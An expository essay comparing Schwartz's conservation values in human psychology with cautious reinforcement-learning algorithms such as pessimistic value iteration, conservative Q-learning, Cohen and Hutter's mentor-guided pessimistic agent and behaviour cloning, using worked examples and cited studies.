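# Cautious reinforcement learning and human conservation values: how far the comparison holds

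## Conservation values in people and caution in learning agents

Conservation values are personal priorities that favour order, self-restraint and existing arrangements over novelty and independence. The term comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values identifies ten broad values. Three of them, security, conformity and tradition, make up the conservation group. (Protecting nature, the more common sense of "conservation", falls under a different value, universalism.) The opposing group, openness to change, covers self-direction, stimulation and part of hedonism.

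Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. Its practitioners also describe some methods as conservative, including a well-known algorithm called Conservative Q Learning. Their reasons are practical, because a program that learns from limited or second-hand evidence can badly overrate an action that hasn't been properly tried. Engineers therefore make the program less likely to take such actions.

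Conservation values in people and caution in learning agents both involve weighing the possible gain from something new against the safety of something familiar. The simplest version of the comparison fails even if we consider only the algorithms, as a small worked example will show. It equates openness to change with what learning theorists call exploration, or trying things out, and conservation with exploitation, or using what one already knows.

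### Schwartz's circle of values

In Schwartz's theory, a value is a broad goal that guides a person across many situations. People share the same ten values but rank them differently. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives the ten from three requirements that every human group has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of the group. Conformity, for instance, comes from the needs for coordination and group survival, since people who live together must hold back impulses that would hurt one another. Self-direction comes largely from the individual's need for mastery.

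The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more their motives conflict. Schwartz summarises the circle with two dimensions. One runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), or roughly from one's own interests to those of other people. The other contrasts openness to change with conservation. Hedonism shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement, so only part of it counts as openness.

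Schwartz defines security as the goal of safety, harmony and stability in society, in personal relationships and in the self. Conformity is the restraint of actions and impulses that would upset or harm others or break social expectations. Tradition is respect for, and commitment to, the customs and ideas that a culture or religion hands down. Self-direction and stimulation lie on the opposite side of the circle. Self-direction means independent thought and action, and his short definition of it includes the word "exploring". Stimulation means excitement, novelty and challenge.

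Conformity and tradition are easy to confuse because both subordinate the self to outside expectations. Schwartz distinguishes them by the source of those expectations. People who value conformity defer to those they meet every day, such as parents, teachers and bosses, who may change their minds, while people who value tradition defer to religious and cultural ideas whose demands were settled in the past. So in a fast-changing office, a conformist may change quickly, but a traditionalist will not.

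Schwartz's theory places security, conformity and tradition opposite openness to change because a single act can rarely serve both sides. A person who defies an authority acts on self-direction and against conformity. A person who seeks novelty helps to weaken old customs. People do hold values from both sides, but they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Tradition conflicts with openness even more strongly than conformity does, so Schwartz places it further out, at the edge of the circle.

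The evidence for the circle comes mostly from questionnaires. One of them describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who cares about having original ideas, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much that person resembles them. Because some people rate everything as important, researchers correct for each respondent's average answer, which leaves the relative priorities. Schwartz reports in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that the circular structure appeared in 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, though most samples were of students or schoolteachers. He also reports that people who rank stimulation high are more ready to adopt innovations, such as the internet, and that people who rank security, conformity and tradition high are less ready.

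A later version of the theory, set out by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Security is split into personal security, which concerns one's immediate surroundings, and societal security, which concerns the stability of the wider society. Conformity is split into compliance with rules and the avoidance of upsetting other people. Part of tradition becomes a separate value, humility, which lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence. In a study of 6,059 people in ten countries, the researchers could tell the 19 values apart and found them in an order close to the predicted one. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, then tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in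 the vast majority of groups.

Distinguishing societal from personal security can matter a good deal. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which valuing societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has negative consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict it. Caring about social order evidently differs from fearing for one's own safety, although the older theory treated both as one value.

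The refined theory also sorts values by whether they serve self-protection or growth. Conservation values serve self-protection. Schwartz argues that people pursue them partly to cope with anxiety about an uncertain social and physical world, by avoiding conflict or maintaining the current order. Openness values serve growth, and the motives behind them are relatively free of anxiety. In *Values that Underlie and Undermine Well-Being*, Sortheix and Schwartz used this distinction to predict that openness to change would go with higher well-being, and found that it did among 121,495 people. This correlation cannot show whether openness makes people happier or happiness makes them more open.

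The division between growth and self-protection only partly matches the division between openness and conservation. Benevolence and universalism are growth values but not openness values. Power is self-protective, because a person can meet a threat by controlling it, but it is not a conservation value. Conservation values seem to differ from other self-protective values in that they protect by restraint and by keeping things as they are.

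The psychological theory already includes uncertainty, which is the main reason to look for a counterpart to conservation values in machines that learn under uncertainty.

### How a learning agent chooses

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward, which the designer has set up to encourage the desired behaviour. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

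Since rewards can come late, the agent needs some measure of how good a state is in the long run. The value of a state *s* under a policy is

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen from *s* onwards, the r's are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 now. A closely related quantity, Q(s, a), gives the same sum for an agent that begins by taking action *a* in state *s*. In practice the agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, and the results are its value estimates.

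Exploitation means choosing the action with the highest current estimated value. A policy that always does this is called "greedy". Because the estimates may be wrong, a greedy agent that finds a decent action early on may repeat it forever and never discover a better one. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from the result. An agent can explore crudely, by acting at random a small fraction of the time, or selectively, by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has seldom tried.

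An agent can explore only where it is free to experiment, and often it is not. A hospital, for example, may hold years of treatment records but not allow a program to try out drugs on patients. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn a policy from a fixed record like this, with no new trials. The policy followed by whoever produced the record, human or machine, is called the behaviour policy. The situations and actions that occur in the record are called the record's data support.

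Errors are harder to correct when an agent learns from a record. An agent that can act will try an action it overrates, collect a poor reward and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error stays in the policy until somebody deploys it. A greedy rule makes the problem worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate, and overrated actions are more likely to rank highest.

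Engineers have responded with three main families of cautious algorithm. Pessimistic algorithms lower a value estimate more when less evidence supports it. A second family keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy, the one that produced the recorded data, often through a KL penalty, which grows as the two policies' action probabilities diverge. Behaviour cloning is the extreme case, training a policy only to reproduce the recorded actions. The third family is for agents that still act and learn in the world. It restricts their exploration, typically by having them maximise reward while keeping a separate expected quantity, such as damage, under a limit.

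### Three options and one index

The difference between caution and exploitation appears in the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, the multi-armed bandit, which is named after slot machines. The agent is always in the same situation and must choose among options whose average rewards it doesn't know.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse a family of rules for this problem that covers exploration, exploitation and caution in one formula. Each option gets an index,

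index = sample mean + a/√n,

where the sample mean is the option's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times anyone has tried it, and *a* is a constant that the designer picks. The agent then takes the option with the highest index. The square root is there because the likely error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so that four times as many trials halve it. A positive *a* therefore rewards an option for being poorly known, and a negative *a* penalises it for the same thing. With *a* at zero the second term vanishes and the rule is greedy.

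In an example with three options, the record contains 100 trials of A with a mean reward of 0.60, four trials of B with a mean of 0.70, and one trial of C with a reward of 0.50.

| Option | Sample mean | Trials | Index, a = +0.5 | Index, a = 0 | Index, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
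| The agent picks | | | C | B | A |

With *a* at +0.5, the agent chooses C, the option with the worst record and the most left to learn about. It chooses B at zero and A at −0.5. These choices depend little on the exact size of *a*, since the agent chooses B for any *a* between −0.25 and +0.4, C above that range and A below it.

Exploitation thus lies between exploration and caution. An agent that loses all interest in exploring moves from C to B and stops there. It moves on to A only if it also counts its ignorance about an option against that option. Unlike an exploiter, it then rejects B, the option with the highest average reward in its own records, and accepts 0.10 less per choice in return for an estimate it can rely on.

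The greedy agent is also not conservative in any ordinary sense. After a hundred satisfactory trials of A, it switches to an option it has tried only four times. It gives no weight to familiarity and would switch again if another option looked slightly better. Most people would call someone who treated jobs, customs or friends this way fickle. If anything in the example corresponds to conservation values, it is the agent with the negative *a*.

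It seems better to keep "exploitation" for acting on the unadjusted estimate, which is what Xiao and colleagues mean by "greedy". The word could also cover choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate, and the cautious agent would then be exploiting. But the explorer chooses this way too, so exploration would also count as exploitation, and the term would no longer distinguish the two.

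This kind of caution also differs from risk aversion, the preference for a less variable outcome over a gamble with a higher average even when the odds are known. The penalty in the index depends only on the number of trials and shrinks towards zero as they increase, whereas a risk-averse person still dislikes a gamble with variable payouts after many trials.

People conflate exploitation and caution partly because the two usually lead to the same choice. An agent returns more often to options that give high rewards, so over time its best option also tends to be the one it knows best, and sticking with it could reflect either motive. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) describes this as a standard confound in bandit experiments on people. One of the paper's tasks avoids it by fixing the first four choices of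 each round, so the better option is not necessarily the better-known one when participants first choose freely.

The usual way of scoring such experiments does not separate caution from exploration. According to *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation*, a review of brain-imaging research, researchers count a choice as exploitative if the participant takes the option with the higher expected value, and as explorative if the option's value is lower or unknown. By that rule, a person who passes over B for the well-tried A is exploring. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a more careful scheme, in which an exploratory choice must also carry a positive bonus for uncertainty. It found that exploratory choices fell from 58 per cent just after a new option appeared to 31 per cent by the end of the phase. The decline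 plausibly shows people settling down, but neither of the scheme's two categories describes someone who avoids an option because it is unfamiliar.

Some people do avoid uncertain options, at least in some settings. Witte and colleagues gave three bandit tasks to 236 people, 175 of whom returned for a second session six weeks later, and estimated how uncertainty affected each person's choices. In two of the tasks, participants tended to favour uncertain options. In the third, where the payouts of four options drifted throughout 200 trials, the average uncertainty bonus was negative in both sessions (−0.41 and −0.47), so participants on average avoided uncertain options, as the agent with *a* at −0.5 does.

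A result like that is a poor basis for inferring anyone's conservation values. The same people leaned one way in one task and the other way in another, and a person's score in one session predicted their score six weeks later only poorly to moderately. When the researchers extracted the component of exploration that the tasks had in common, they found no significant correlation with how exploratory people said they were. None of the questionnaires measured Schwartz's values directly. One measured the personality trait of openness, which other research links to self-direction, so the lack of correlation is at least mild evidence against a single trait underlying both slot-machine choices and values, though noisy measurement could have hidden a real link.

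### The question and the main answers

The example gives a first reason to doubt that conservation values are simply exploitation, but it leaves open whether they are a form of caution. The answer may differ for security, tradition and conformity. On a functional view, a pessimistic algorithm and a person who values security both have to act when evidence is limited and a mistake could do serious harm, so the likeness between them is real even though the person has anxieties and the algorithm has a penalty term. Tradition may be closer to behaviour cloning, since a cloned policy repeats what its predecessors did without estimating whether they were right. Conformity may be different again, because a rule that holds whatever the reward for breaking it looks more like a limit separate from reward than a low estimate of reward.

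The view opposed to all of these is that the resemblance is only in behaviour. An algorithm is cautious in order to get reward or to avoid outcomes its designer has marked as undesirable, whereas a person may care about a custom or a stable society for its own sake, and may still care despite evidence that something else would bring greater benefits.

Part of this disagreement is about what "the same" should mean, which no experiment will settle. Other parts depend on facts: when keeping to past behaviour gives better results, whether caution fades once good evidence is available, and whether language models that developers instruct or train to be careful acquire any of the features that distinguish human conservation values from exploitation.

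## The case that pessimism and the security motive solve one problem

A functional view defines caution by the problem it solves, regardless of what it consists of. Birds and bats both fly, though their wings are built differently. Similarly, a person's unease about an unfamiliar drug and a program's penalty on poorly tested drugs could be two solutions to the same problem.

The problem is how to act on little evidence when some errors are permanent. An agent that tries an unfamiliar option may find something slightly better than what it has. It may also die, go bankrupt or wreck the machine it controls, and then have no later chance to use what it learned. Any agent facing this risk does well to distrust unfamiliar options. Pessimism and the security motive both solve this problem only if pessimistic algorithms deal with a lack of evidence and the security motive responds to that lack, not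 just to something that often accompanies it.

### How a fixed record produces overestimates

Suppose a hospital's records contain one trial of each of ten treatments, all equally good, with a true average benefit of 0. Each result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to be too high as too low. But a greedy learner picks the treatment with the highest result, and the highest of ten such results is about 1.54 on average. If the learner uses that result as its estimate, it overestimates the treatment's benefit by about 1.54 on average.

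*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces this error to the link between the choice and the noise: the greedy learner picks a treatment partly because its noise was favourable. If somebody had picked a treatment before seeing the results, the expected error would have been zero. With 100 trials of each treatment, the expected error shrinks to about 0.15, but real records seldom cover treatments so evenly. If nine treatments have 100 trials each and the tenth has only one, the learner picks the tenth about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, it overrates it by about 0.9 on average.

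Errors also build up over a series of decisions. The value estimate for an action includes the estimated value of the next state, which is already the highest of several noisy estimates. With three ten-way choices in a row, one trial per option, and every option leading to the same next choice, the first estimate is too high by about 4.6.

An offline learner can't correct these errors with new trials, and *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why more training on the same record doesn't help either. Training checks the estimates only against recorded actions, while the new policy keeps moving towards the actions with the highest estimates, including those the record hardly covers. The policy therefore tends to choose actions whose value has been overestimated.

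### A penalty for thin evidence

Jin and colleagues' remedy adapts value iteration, a standard method of planning that starts at the last step of a task and works backwards. At the last step, an action is worth its estimated reward. One step earlier, it is worth its estimated reward plus the estimated value of whatever state comes next, and so on back to the start. Their version, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty at each step:

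Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − b(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the estimated reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. V(next state) is the average value of the states that followed this action in the record, using values the algorithm has already computed. The penalty b(s, a) must be at least as large as the likely error in the other two terms. The algorithm then limits Q to the possible range. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and three steps remain, Q must lie between 0 and 3. The algorithm picks the action with the highest Q in each state, stores that Q as the state's value, and moves back a step.

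When the states are few enough to count, the penalty can depend directly on the number of trials. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses

b(s, a) = H√(L/N(s, a)),

where N(s, a) is how often the action occurs in that state in the record. H is the number of steps in the task, and it appears because a longer task has more reward at stake. L grows slowly with the number of states and actions and with the confidence the designer demands. An action with no trials at all gets the maximum, H√L.

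When a pessimistic agent works backwards from later choices, it may avoid an action it knows well because that action leads to a poorly known choice, which the slot-machine example in the previous section could not show. Suppose a delivery program can take a main road or a side road, and has records of 100 trips down each. The roads themselves bring no reward. The main road leads to a junction where the best exit has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials, and the side road leads to a junction where one exit scored 0.90 on its only trial. With the simpler penalty of 0.5/√N, the junctions are worth 0.55 and 0.40. Subtracting a further 0.05 for each road leaves the main road worth 0.50 and the side road worth 0.35. The pessimistic agent therefore takes the main road, while a greedy agent takes the side road. A person might similarly turn down a routine meeting because it could lead to a job abroad.

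The penalty changes the learner's choice only when some options are better tested than others. In the hospital example with one barely tried treatment, a penalty of 2/√N cuts the chance of picking that treatment from about 44 per cent to under 3 per cent. If all ten treatments have one trial each, however, the penalty lowers all ten estimates equally and the learner makes the same choice as before.

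Jin and colleagues prove that, if the penalties are at least as large as the errors, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most twice the total penalty the best policy would be expected to incur. A record with many gaps can therefore still be good enough, as long as it covers the best course of action. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is that the agent avoids poorly recorded regions even when their true value might be high.

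*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats penalties for poorly covered actions as the natural approach, but how large they should be is harder to settle. The value of L in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* includes a factor of 2,000, which suits a proof better than a working system. With ten states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, the penalty exceeds the largest possible total reward until an action has nearly 15,000 trials. Practitioners choose smaller penalties. In a toy example, *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns rules for adjusting a patient's treatment over time, found pessimistic value iteration highly sensitive to the scale of its penalty. So two sensible designers with the same data could build agents that differ considerably in caution, much as two people with similar experience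 can rank security differently.

The penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed, but *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the two are used for very different reasons. An agent with too large a bonus goes to the unfamiliar place and discovers its mistake. The penalty protects an offline agent, which can't discover its mistakes by going there.

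### Conservative Q-learning

Counting trials breaks down when the states are, say, camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. The method of Kumar and colleagues, conservative Q-learning, avoids counting by changing what the program tries to minimise in training. In words, its loss is

α × [average Q of actions the new policy favours − average Q of recorded actions] + ½ × average (Q − target)².

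The squared term is the ordinary part, which pulls each estimate towards a target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The first term in the square brackets pushes down the estimates of actions that the new policy is likely to take. In a common version it acts as a soft maximum, so the push falls mostly on whichever action currently has the highest estimate. The second term in the brackets is subtracted, so it pushes up the estimates of actions in the record. If the new policy takes the same actions as the record, in the same proportions, the two pushes cancel. α sets the strength of both pushes relative to the ordinary part.

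When a simple table holds a separate estimate for each action, the minimum is easy to find:

Q = target − α × (π/π_β − 1),

where π is the probability that the new policy takes the action and π_β is its frequency under the behaviour policy. Take α = 0.1. An action that makes up 5 per cent of the record, and that the new policy would take half the time, has a ratio of 10 and loses 0.9. An action that makes up 80 per cent of the record, and that the new policy would take 40 per cent of the time, gains 0.05. Some individual estimates can therefore end up too high. Kumar and colleagues prove only that, with a large enough α, the estimate for the policy as a whole doesn't exceed its true value. They chose this weaker guarantee on purpose, because forcing every single estimate below its true value would make the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

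The formula no longer includes the number of trials. At a given α, an action that makes up 5 per cent of the record gets the same penalty whether that means five trials or 50,000. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the record grows, but the designer has to lower it. Otherwise, the algorithm penalises actions that are uncommon in the record, which are often, but not always, poorly known. Kumar and colleagues also prove that their method amounts to maximising reward, as estimated from the record, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. It therefore belongs to two of the families of cautious algorithm, pessimism and staying close to past behaviour.

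In tests, the method's policies often earned two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, and on several realistic datasets of human behaviour it was the only method tested that beat simple behaviour cloning. For the functional view, these results support the claim that caution helps when an agent learns from a record, but they give less support to the claim that caution helps by tracking the agent's ignorance.

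### Planning for the worst plausible world

A designer can also make an agent pessimistic without subtracting a penalty. The agent judges each policy by how it would do under the least favourable account of the world that fits the evidence, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) apply this approach to fixed records in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They judge each policy by its lowest plausible value from the starting point, because penalties on every state and action can make the agent too pessimistic and cause it to miss good policies.

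Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the idea to an idealised agent. The agent has a large set of world models, each of which gives the probabilities of observations and rewards after any sequence of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates it on new evidence. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of those models is highest.

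Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar action is worth 0.6 under all of them, while a new action is worth 0.9, 0.2 and 0 respectively. With β at 0.80, the agent considers only the most probable model and takes the new action. With β at 0.95, it also considers the second model, under which the new action is worth only 0.2, so it takes the familiar one. The new action is worth about 0.83 when averaged across all three models by probability, so the more cautious agent gives up about 0.23 in expected value. β determines how many models the agent considers, and therefore how improbable a bad possibility must be before the agent ignores it.

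An agent like this might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to their probabilities. It then calculates the value of following the mentor if both were right. The agent lets the mentor act if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

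Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could detect, the probability that the agent never brings it about for the first time approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. The mentor may still cause it.

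The proof relies on the fact that, for any such event, the agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't distinguish this model from the truth, so they never reduce its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Uneventful experience doesn't reduce the agent's caution about a first breach, because this model predicts that experience too. By contrast, the penalty in pessimistic value iteration shrinks with every relevant trial.

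This algorithm comes closer than the others to what people usually mean by conservative. The proof applies equally to beneficial firsts, such as a new cure, and to catastrophes. But the agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would use any regularity that its evidence made 99 per cent certain, and that people miss many of these regularities.

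The result requires the true world to be among the agent's models, and the performance guarantees hold only in the limit. Nobody could run the agent as described except with very simple models. The required β can also be very close to 1. The bound on the probability of failure is (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the catastrophe model. If that initial probability is one in a thousand, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand could help by making the true model more probable from the start.

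### False alarms and missed dangers

Biologists explain animals' caution much as the engineers explain caution in their systems. Nesse (2018) observes in *The smoke detector principle* that the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety, often go off when they aren't needed. A smoke detector that sounds whenever somebody burns toast is annoying, but one adjusted never to do so might miss a fire. If a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger, a well-designed defence will produce many false alarms.

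If fleeing gives complete protection at a loss of 1, and failing to flee from a lion means a loss of 100, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. At a 5 per cent chance, staying means an average loss of 5, while fleeing means a loss of 1. Nesse uses the same ratio, with a flight that uses 100 calories and an attack that does harm equivalent to 10,000. He concludes that 99 per cent of flights will be normal false alarms, although strictly this applies to noises at the 1 in 100 threshold. Noises that are stronger evidence of a lion would produce fewer false alarms. Better information also reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe.

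Nesse writes about bodily and emotional defences, so applying his argument to values is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since Schwartz holds that people pursue conservation values partly to cope with anxiety about an uncertain world. Yamamori and Robinson (2023) note in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* that researchers commonly link anxiety to distant or uncertain threats and fear to near ones. Supporters of the functional view can say that security values make people cautious about uncertain threats throughout their lives, as anxiety does for shorter periods, such as during an evening walk.

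If they are right, people who value security should avoid risks. The evidence mostly supports this, but weakly. Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024), in *One and the same?*, surveyed 212 people in Poland and 127 students in Germany about their values and economic preferences. As they had predicted, people who held conservation values more strongly tended to be less willing to take risks, while those who valued openness to change tended to be more willing. The links between values and preferences were weak to moderate. Weinstein reports the same pattern for risks people take online.

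Levontin and Bardi (2019), in *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation*, describe conservation values as including a motive for predictability and avoiding risks. They expected people who value security to aim at avoiding failure in their studies or work. The correlation was 0.16 in both student samples (146 and 352 people) and 0.04 among 182 employees, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the students, valuing power correlated more strongly with avoiding failure, at 0.23 and 0.24. Since power is a self-protective value but not a conservation value, these results fit a general link with self-protection better than a specific link with conservation.

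Questionnaires record what people say about themselves. In *Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions* (Chuang, Su and Goh, 2020), 43 young adults accepted or rejected 225 gambles after seeing the odds and the stake, for example a 71 per cent chance of winning 48 points and a 29 per cent chance of losing 48. Participants who prioritised security rejected more gambles.

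Other experiments count against a general link. *Do Human Values Explain Economic Behavior?* found that Schwartz's values helped explain behaviour in games with others, such as sharing money or trusting a partner, but not choices without a strategic element, such as those between lotteries. *Do personal values explain variation in satisficing measures of risk* looked at people who would give up higher potential returns to protect their worst outcome, a preference that resembles Cohen and Hutter's rule. These people leaned towards values centred on their own outcomes, and away from concern for others or for established institutions. That may suit personal security, but it fits poorly with extending the comparison to tradition and conformity.

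### Three kinds of caution

So far "caution" has meant at least three different things. The case that pessimism and the security motive solve one problem depends on which of those meanings apply to both people and algorithms.

One kind of caution is a response to *unequal consequences of error*. An animal may know that the chance of a lion is exactly 5 per cent and still flee, because staying when there is a lion is a hundred times worse than fleeing when there isn't. Another kind is *risk aversion* with known odds, as when a person prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150, an example from Scharfbillig and colleagues. A third is *distrust of unknown odds*, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A person may happily bet on a coin they know is fair but refuse the same bet on a coin that could be biased either way.

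These three kinds of caution differ in what would remove them. Learning the odds removes distrust of unknown odds but not the other two. Making a miss no more harmful than a false alarm removes the response to unequal harms. Risk aversion disappears only when the outcomes stop varying.

| | Unequal costs of error | Risk aversion with known odds | Distrust of unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-detector principle | Yes | No | Not needed |
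| Pessimistic value iteration | Only through the rewards | No | Yes, fading with trials |
| Conservative Q-learning | Only through the rewards | No | Indirectly, through rarity in the record |
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Through the rewards and the catastrophe models | No | Yes, and lasting for first-time events |
| Security motive | Plausible | Some evidence, mixed | Hardly tested |

Nesse's animal is not a pessimist, because it flees at the slightest noise only when meeting a lion would be far worse than fleeing needlessly. A greedy agent with accurate estimates, given a reward of −1 for fleeing and −100 for meeting a lion, will flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 per cent, even with no penalty for uncertainty. The agent is exploiting what it already knows, though its behaviour can look like distrust of the unfamiliar.

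The algorithms are not risk-averse in the economists' sense. Each ranks policies by expected reward, so with perfect knowledge of the odds it would rank the sure $100 and the even gamble equally, although in conservative Q-learning this requires the designer to lower α to zero. Some versions of pessimistic value iteration, including the one in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are a near exception. Their penalty also depends on how much outcomes vary, because the average of a variable quantity is harder to estimate. Such an agent will seem to avoid variation at first, but this tendency disappears as trials accumulate.

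The functional view does best where one kind of error is worse than the other and the odds are unknown. Suppose an animal has heard a certain rustle 50 times without a lion appearing. Its estimate of the danger is zero, so a greedy animal would stay put. But at the usual 95 per cent level, that record is also compatible with a danger of nearly 6 per cent per rustle, and the animal should flee at anything above 1 per cent. It would need about 300 harmless rustles to rule out a danger above that threshold, assuming it can find out what caused the noises it ran from. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, five harmless rustles would be enough. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the longer a sensible animal stays wary of a noise that has always been harmless.

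The evidence doesn't yet show that the security motive responds to unknown odds. It probably does, because people who value security often face such odds in decisions about savings, illness or war. But Chuang and colleagues displayed the odds on every trial, so participants who rejected more gambles were not reacting to missing odds. They may have been averse to risk, or they may have counted losses more heavily than gains, and these explanations are hard to separate when a gamble wins or loses the same number of points. Weinstein's result is more relevant because hardly anyone knows the odds of online risks, but people may avoid those risks because having their identity stolen is so much worse than spending a few minutes on precautions.

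The security motive may also be broader than any of the three. In explaining Schwartz's theory, *Competing for the same value segments?* gives avoiding danger and having a strong government as examples of security. A citizen might want a strong government as insurance against unknown threats, or might simply consider it part of a good society.

An experiment could settle the narrower question. Researchers would measure people's values, offer them gambles with hidden odds, and then offer the same gambles with the odds revealed. If people who value security are more reluctant than others only while the odds are hidden, their caution works like pessimism. If they stay just as reluctant after seeing that the odds are good, their caution has more to do with how much the outcomes vary or how bad a loss would be.

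## The case that behaviour cloning works like tradition

Few people who keep a custom could say what would happen if they dropped it, because usually neither they nor anyone they know has tried. Pessimistic algorithms are therefore an awkward match for tradition, because they still estimate what each option is worth. Behaviour cloning is a closer match because it makes no such estimates. On this view a tradition is inherited behaviour that people keep because it has worked, and following it gives them the benefit of experience they never had and reasons they can't state.

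### The argument from inherited wisdom

The British politician Edmund Burke gave the classic version of the argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He defended what he called prejudice, meaning untaught judgement handed down over generations. He wrote that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations and ages have accumulated.

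This is partly an argument about sample size. Most people marry once or twice and never see a constitution replaced, so their own lives teach them little about either. A society has a record of millions of marriages and many governments. *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* quotes Burke's further point that a state's prosperity may depend on obscure causes that look trivial at first. A reformer could remove one without noticing, so Burke recommends "infinite caution" before anyone pulls down an institution that has served tolerably well for ages.

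Burke thought that customs have reasons behind them. He praised thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in a prejudice and then keep both the prejudice and the reason. He also valued prejudice for its speed, since someone who relies on it in an emergency can decide while someone reasoning from scratch is still hesitating.

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how customs could come to contain wisdom that nobody put there. Groups adopt practices for many reasons, or by accident, and those with useful practices grow richer and more numerous. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3605* (2021), he traces most steps in cultural evolution to individuals who broke traditional rules. Their new rules spread because the groups that followed them prospered, not because anyone understood the rules to be better. So Hayek's argument for keeping inherited rules depends on somebody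 having broken earlier ones. The Cato Institute points out that he firmly rejected the label "conservative" and expected sexual customs to change once the old taboos had lost their purpose.

Both arguments assume that bad practices tend to die out, which is not true everywhere. They also assume that people can pass on a useful practice without understanding it, an assumption psychologists have tested.

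### Copying without understanding

In an experiment in Lille, 14 chains of five students tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. From the first student to the fifth, the average speed of the final wheel rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, against a maximum of about 154. Scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10.

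Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a version of the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and found the same general trends, but they argue that it records what people do and can't show how they think. Olivier Morin makes a related objection in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He argues that imperfect understanding is still some understanding, and the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. The experiment seems to support a modest version of Hayek's claim, that a practice can improve even when people's understanding of it doesn't.

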